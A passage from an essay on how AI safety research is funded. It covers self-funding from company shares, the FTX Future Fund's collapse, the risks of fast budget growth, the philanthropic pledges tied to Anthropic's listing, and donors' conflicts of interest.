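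Money is only one possible reason for these gaps. A professor's child also learns early what a research career looks like and whom to ask for advice. But the gaps exist in occupations that usually pay people from the start, or at least from the beginning of a PhD. A field that expects newcomers to work unpaid for a year before anyone funds them will probably select even more strongly for family wealth. Suppose 1,000 people could do good safety research and one in ten can afford a year without income. If everyone has to start unpaid, the field can recruit from only 100 of them, and it will lose most of the best people because their parents are no richer than anyone else's.

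A small grant can solve much of this problem. BlueDot's quick grants of up to $20,000 would cover six months of expenses for someone who lives on $40,000 a year. That may be long enough to produce something that a larger funder can judge. The same grant would make little difference to a newcomer with rich parents.

This selection also makes it hard to compare self-funded researchers with grantees. Any advantage in the self-funded researchers' work may come from better schools and contacts rather than from their freedom, and any shortfall may arise because some of them fund themselves only after every funder has rejected them. A fair comparison would require knowing who had applied for grants and how reviewers had scored their applications.

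### Self-funded work on AI safety

Shares in AI companies could make some safety researchers financially independent quite quickly. In the earlier example, Ines's shares vest at $50,000 a month after the first six months. If tax takes 40 percent, she keeps $30,000 a month. Six years of living costs at $100,000 a year come to $600,000, so she could pay for the whole proof with 20 months of vested shares. She might need less if she invested the money. She would need $2.5 million to live forever on returns of 4 percent a year.

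She also has to be able to sell her shares, which employees of a private company often can't do until the company lists them or arranges a sale. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, its first such offer. Would-be buyers reportedly struggled to find employees willing to sell, and many staff seem to value the company more highly than investors do. Some of the money will go to charities instead of the owners' research, since all seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth.

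A former employee who keeps her shares isn't entirely independent, because her savings still depend on the value of the company she may want to criticise. A successful campaign to slow AI development could make her poorer. If the shares crashed, she might also react like the innovative workers whose houses lost value. She can reduce both problems by selling some shares and spreading the money across other investments, though she would miss any further gains on the shares she sold.

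Independent wealth is best suited to funding work on proofs and conceptual arguments, along with experiments on models that anyone can download. A team that trains models could spend Ines's $600,000 on computing in a few weeks, and even a large fortune doesn't guarantee access to a company's unreleased models.

The evidence on how safety researchers use private money is only anecdotal. Statements by Joe Carlsmith, Jacob Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo about their company shares show that money and independence matter to people who join or leave AI companies. But Kokotajlo gave up his shares for his freedom rather than using wealth to pay for research time, and none of the three describes spending years on a hard safety problem while living on savings.

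Company share sales could provide better evidence. If a company lets only employees with a certain length of service sell shares, researchers could compare those just above the limit with those just below it, who would be similar in most other ways. Two years later, they could ask both groups whether they had left and what they were working on. They would need to count unpaid research as work to distinguish people who had left to do research on their own from people who had retired.

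## What happens when funding stops or grows fast

Researchers who live on savings can estimate how long their money will last, but those on grants have to guess whether funders will still have money for their subject several years from now. If Ines gives up a permanent teaching post to work on her proof, she may not get the post back when the money runs out.

Suppose Ines's funding has a 90 percent chance each year of continuing for another year. She has a 59 percent chance of a salary for all six years. If she did six one-year projects instead, she could expect to finish 78 percent of them, because she would keep the early results even if the funding stopped. If the yearly chance were only 70 percent, she could expect to finish about half of the short projects, but her chance of six years on the proof would be 17 percent. Unreliable funding therefore pushes people towards short projects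 even if every funder would prefer long ones.

### The FTX Future Fund

AI safety researchers abruptly lost a large funder in November 2022. The Future Fund gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and his colleagues. It started in February 2022 and had committed more than $160 million to AI safety, biosecurity and other causes by September. Its staff resigned on 10 November and said they would probably be unable to honour many of the grants they had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and Bankman-Fried later went to prison for fraud.

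There seems to be no public list of the unpaid grants, so we don't know how many safety researchers lost money. People who had already received their grants might have to return them, because the administrators of a bankrupt company can demand some earlier payments back. A commenter on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* said some organisations didn't want to spend their FTX money for this reason. ARC, which had run the contest on eliciting latent knowledge, said it would return $1.25 million. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, had received $6.5 million, and FTX's administrators were still asking about it almost a year later.

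Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost FTX grants, and other funders helped too, but they didn't replace all the money. In mid-2023 John Wentworth wrote that the field's main shortage was now money. For years grantmakers had told him they had more money than good projects, but now he was hearing that the Long-Term Future Fund couldn't afford all the grants it wanted to make, and that another funding round had far more promising applicants than it could support. He said this was mostly word of mouth. He advised applicants to ask for less, and thought grants for training newcomers made much less sense for the time being.

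The commenter who described the worries about repayment thought the shortage had begun with FTX's collapse. FTX had given money out freely, which drew new people into the field, and they were still there when the money disappeared. A donor who leaves after a year can therefore make funding harder to get, even for people who never took the donor's money. Suppose funders can support 100 of 150 suitable applicants, and a new donor attracts 100 more people and then goes bankrupt. The original funders now have 250 applicants for the same 100 grants, so an applicant's chance falls from 67 to 40 percent.

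Others in the discussion attributed the shortage partly to a lack of grantmakers. According to one commenter, Open Philanthropy staff said they had too few qualified people to give the money out faster. Another replied that Open Philanthropy had publicly raised its standard for grants because there was less money overall. Both explanations could be true. Commenters estimated that Open Philanthropy also supplied between 40 percent and two-thirds of the Long-Term Future Fund's money, so the two funders weren't fully independent.

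Nobody seems to have established when funding recovered. Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding doubled between 2024 and 2025, so the shortage had probably eased for large organisations two to three years after the collapse, too late to help anyone who had taken another job by then.

### When a research budget doubles

A sudden increase in funding can also go badly, because money usually grows faster than the number of people who can use it well. In 1998 the economist Austan Goolsbee found that increases in US government research spending significantly raised the pay of scientists and engineers, especially in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Training a scientist takes years, so much of the extra money went to people who were already doing research. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research spending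 achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high.

Suppose a funder pays 100 able researchers $200,000 each, which costs $20 million a year. The budget doubles, but the number of able researchers rises by only a fifth, to 120. If the funder spends everything on their pay, then

new pay / old pay = 2/1.2 = 1.67

Each researcher now earns about $333,000. The funder gets 20 more researchers for an extra $20 million, or $1 million each, five times the old salary. The funder could also keep pay the same or save some of the money.

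| Use of the $40 million | Able researchers | Others hired | Pay | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise pay | 120 | 0 | $333,000 | $0 |
| Keep pay the same and hire more people | 120 | 80 | $200,000 | $0 |
| Keep pay the same and save the rest | 120 | 0 | $200,000 | $16m |

Hiring the other 80 people is worthwhile if they do useful work, but supervising them may take up the able researchers' time. If the funder saved the $16 million and the budget later disappeared, the money would pay all 120 able researchers for another eight months. However, the funder can save it only if the 20 newcomers will accept the old salary. If they would otherwise join an AI company for much more, it may take higher pay to recruit them.

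The NIH's budget doubled from about $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, and universities built new laboratories and hired scientists whom they expected to win grants. Then the budget almost stopped growing. The agency had already promised most of each year's money to grants from earlier years, so little was left for new ones. Applications nearly doubled between 1998 and 2006, and the share that the agency funded fell from about 30 percent in 2003 to about 20 percent in 2006. Young scientists who had started their training during the boom were looking for jobs just as jobs became scarce.

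AI safety may be going through a faster version of this. Manifund's totals more than tripled from 2025 to 2026, while Stephen McAleese's estimates imply that the number of full-time workers grew by about 40 percent a year between 2022 and 2025. Multi-year commitments make the gap between funding and staff growth look larger than it is. Funders can also buy computing much faster than they can find people, and AI agents now let one researcher use a lot of it. The number of capable people therefore limits growth less than it did in biology, at least for work where researchers are trying to improve a score. Most of the money for work like Ines's proof still has to go to paying people.

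Philanthropists are having the same argument. In July, Asterisk, the magazine that published *What should we do about all this AI money?*, held a debate between the political theorist Rob Reich and Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive. One question was whether there are enough talented people to absorb the money. Kumar Garg, who matches donors with scientific projects, says in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

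### Money that depends on AI shares

Much of the expected growth in funding depends on the share prices of a few companies. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) confirms the date and the $1.5 trillion valuation, which includes shares that Anthropic may still have to issue. Its existing shares alone were worth about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The first trade was at $111.50, but by 23 November the price had fallen to $87.64.

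In February, when Anthropic first let employees sell shares, investors had valued it at $380 billion. The table shows what the founders' pledge to give away 80 percent of their shares was worth at different prices. The February figure comes from Transformer and uses Forbes' estimate of the founders' stakes. The October figure comes from *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). The last two rows apply later prices to the 1.69 billion shares that Sataua reports the founders hold.

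| Date | Basis | Value of the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | $380bn valuation | $38bn |
| October 2026 | Latest private share price | $79bn |
| 18 November 2026 | $83 a share | $112bn |
| 23 November 2026 | $87.64 a share | About $118bn |
| After a further fall of 80 percent | $17.53 a share | About $24bn |

Even the last figure is more than ten times Manifund's total for AI safety in 2026. But the founders haven't said how much will go to AI safety, and they can change their minds. In its filing, Anthropic describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders may also have to wait up to a year to sell all their shares.

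Employees' donations are closer to being paid out. About half of Anthropic's staff have joined a programme in which the company adds one share for each share they pledge, or three if they joined early enough. TechCrunch estimates that employees have pledged about $23 billion and that the company will add about $53 billion. Employees could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day, but many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Many may also give through donor-advised funds, which let a donor take the tax deduction now and choose a charity later, with no deadline for paying the money out. A researcher who resigns today expecting a grant from this money would be taking a risk much like the one people took with FTX.

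Anthropic has also put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. The fund could support non-profits or directly pay groups of people, such as workers affected by AI. Anthropic hasn't said when it will start paying out.

The OpenAI Foundation held about 26 percent of OpenAI after the company's restructuring in October 2025, a stake worth roughly $130 billion at the time. New investors have probably reduced that percentage since. Manifund expects the foundation to give $250 million for AI resilience in 2026, which is about 0.2 percent of that $130 billion. If the stake lost 80 percent of its value, the same gift would be about 1 percent of what remained. The foundation could therefore keep giving at this rate through a crash, although its board might not want to.

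Berger expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American giving, which he says would equal four or five Gates Foundations (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). The $40 billion figure comes from a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. She estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in charitable assets, and she assumed donors would spend 10 percent of them a year. If donors spent 5 percent, they would give about $18 billion a year. Berger says he has "basically no idea" how much of the money Coefficient Giving will handle, because Anthropic's donors are separate individuals.

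The money would go to all causes, including global health and animal welfare, but even 5% of it would double AI safety funding in a single year. Five percent of $37 billion is $1.85 billion, the same as Manifund's total for the field in 2026.

Companies' own safety teams also depend on investors. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That total is about 13 years of revenue at its latest quarterly rate. About $70 billion is due within 12 months, and Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so a fall in its share price wouldn't immediately force it to close a safety team. If revenue also fell for several years, Anthropic would still owe the money for computing and might have to cut staff. It might also have chips that customers no longer needed,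 which safety researchers could use if the company didn't rent them out.

A researcher living on vested shares faces the same risk unless she has sold them. Someone who lost a company job might therefore find that grants and her own savings had shrunk too.

### Whether donors will spare the companies

Critics think people who got rich from AI companies will avoid funding anyone who threatens those companies. Transformer quotes a forum user who predicted that such donors would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Transformer also says groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of more powerful AI, are unlikely to get much of the money. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of not funding her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

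This could happen even if donors act in good faith. Someone who works at Anthropic probably believes that careful companies should keep building AI, or she would have left. She may think that a group testing Anthropic's models deserves her money more than a group trying to stop the company from building them. If thousands of colleagues agree with her, campaigns for a halt will have little money while testing has plenty.

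Under Anthropic's safety policy, as revised in February 2026, independent bodies should review the company's claims and must have no financial interest in it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, has noted that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to non-profits that might do these reviews. This could put outside reviewers in a particularly awkward position, because a non-profit might own no Anthropic shares and still depend on people who do. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of leading AI companies now depends on those companies' valuations.

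Anthropic's founders will also keep their influence over the company after giving away most of their shares. A special share gives them 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, though a separate trust chooses most of the board. Each founder can help decide how to use that vote while keeping just 2 percent of the ordinary shares they held at the listing. A non-profit that takes a founder's money could therefore be reviewing a company that its donor still helps control.

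Jaan Tallinn's case is some evidence against the critics. He has a large stake in Anthropic, yet Manifund lists speed limits, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches among the AI measures he wants to support. Several of these could cost Anthropic a lot of money. But he is only one donor, and he was worried about AI long before he invested in Anthropic. Employees whose wealth and friends come from the company may behave differently.

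Some funders have adopted rules to limit these conflicts. By default, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, donate their stakes in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that neither profits from companies that Coefficient Giving's policy grants might affect. The malaria charity says Coefficient Giving expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. The rule doesn't apply to the shares of new donors who give through Coefficient Giving.

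The Astralis Foundation goes further by refusing money from major AI companies, their employees, governments, and political parties active in AI policy. This gives its grantees a much stronger claim to independence, but the foundation gives up the largest new source of money in the field. AI safety would have much less money if every funder did the same, but researchers who want to criticise the companies have few places to apply if only one does.

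Defenders also point out that there are more donors than before. Tuna told Stanford PACS, Stanford University's centre for research on philanthropy, that Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025. At least some of that probably went to global health, where its fundraising from outside donors has been most visible. Having more donors makes it less likely that one person's opinion will decide a grant, but it does little about a conflict of interest they all share. A hundred Anthropic employees may therefore offer less independence than two donors whose money comes from unrelated industries.

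Researchers could test the critics' prediction once employees start giving. They could compare how fast funding grows for groups that want binding limits on AI companies and for groups of similar size and quality that help the companies with testing. Much faster growth for the testing groups would support the critics, though donors might sincerely think those groups are more effective.

### What grantmakers expect from a crash

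In October 2026 Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, prepared questions for an AI safety strategy meeting and collected comments from about five people. He asked how likely leading AI companies are to lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter said that Claude's estimate was 10 percent and that their own guess would have been higher. These are rough guesses, but successful technology companies do sometimes lose much of their value. Nvidia's shares fell by about half in 2022 and later rose far above their old price.

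If the chance of such a crash really is 10 percent every two years, the chance of at least one during the six years Ines needs is 27 percent. Her risk of losing her salary would be smaller, because some funders would keep paying through a crash, but it is large enough that she should ask a funder how its money is invested.

One commenter suggested that a crash might matter less because funding would be worth much less in that world. Whether that's right depends on why the companies lose their value. If AI stops improving, the danger is less urgent, and Ines has more time to finish. But the companies could also lose value because competitors undercut their prices, or because a government shuts one down in favour of another, as Chen suggests. AI could then keep getting more powerful while the money for safety disappeared.

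A crash would probably make researchers cheaper to hire too. If rising budgets push up pay, as Goolsbee found, falling budgets should push it down, and companies might lay off people whom grantmakers could not afford before. A funder with $100 million in government bonds could then achieve more than it can now. However, another commenter says some Anthropic employees believe an AI slowdown would bring down the whole economy, in which case many investments outside AI would also lose value.

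Donors can reduce the risk by selling some shares early and paying for several years in advance. Jeff Kaufman, who works on biosecurity, told Transformer that, unlike some recipients of FTX money, recipients of donations from Anthropic employees wouldn't have to return them after a crash, because the employees had earned their shares legitimately. A three-year grant would protect Ines from a crash more reliably if the funder paid it all at the start, but the funder then couldn't cut off her funding if her approach turned out to be wrong.
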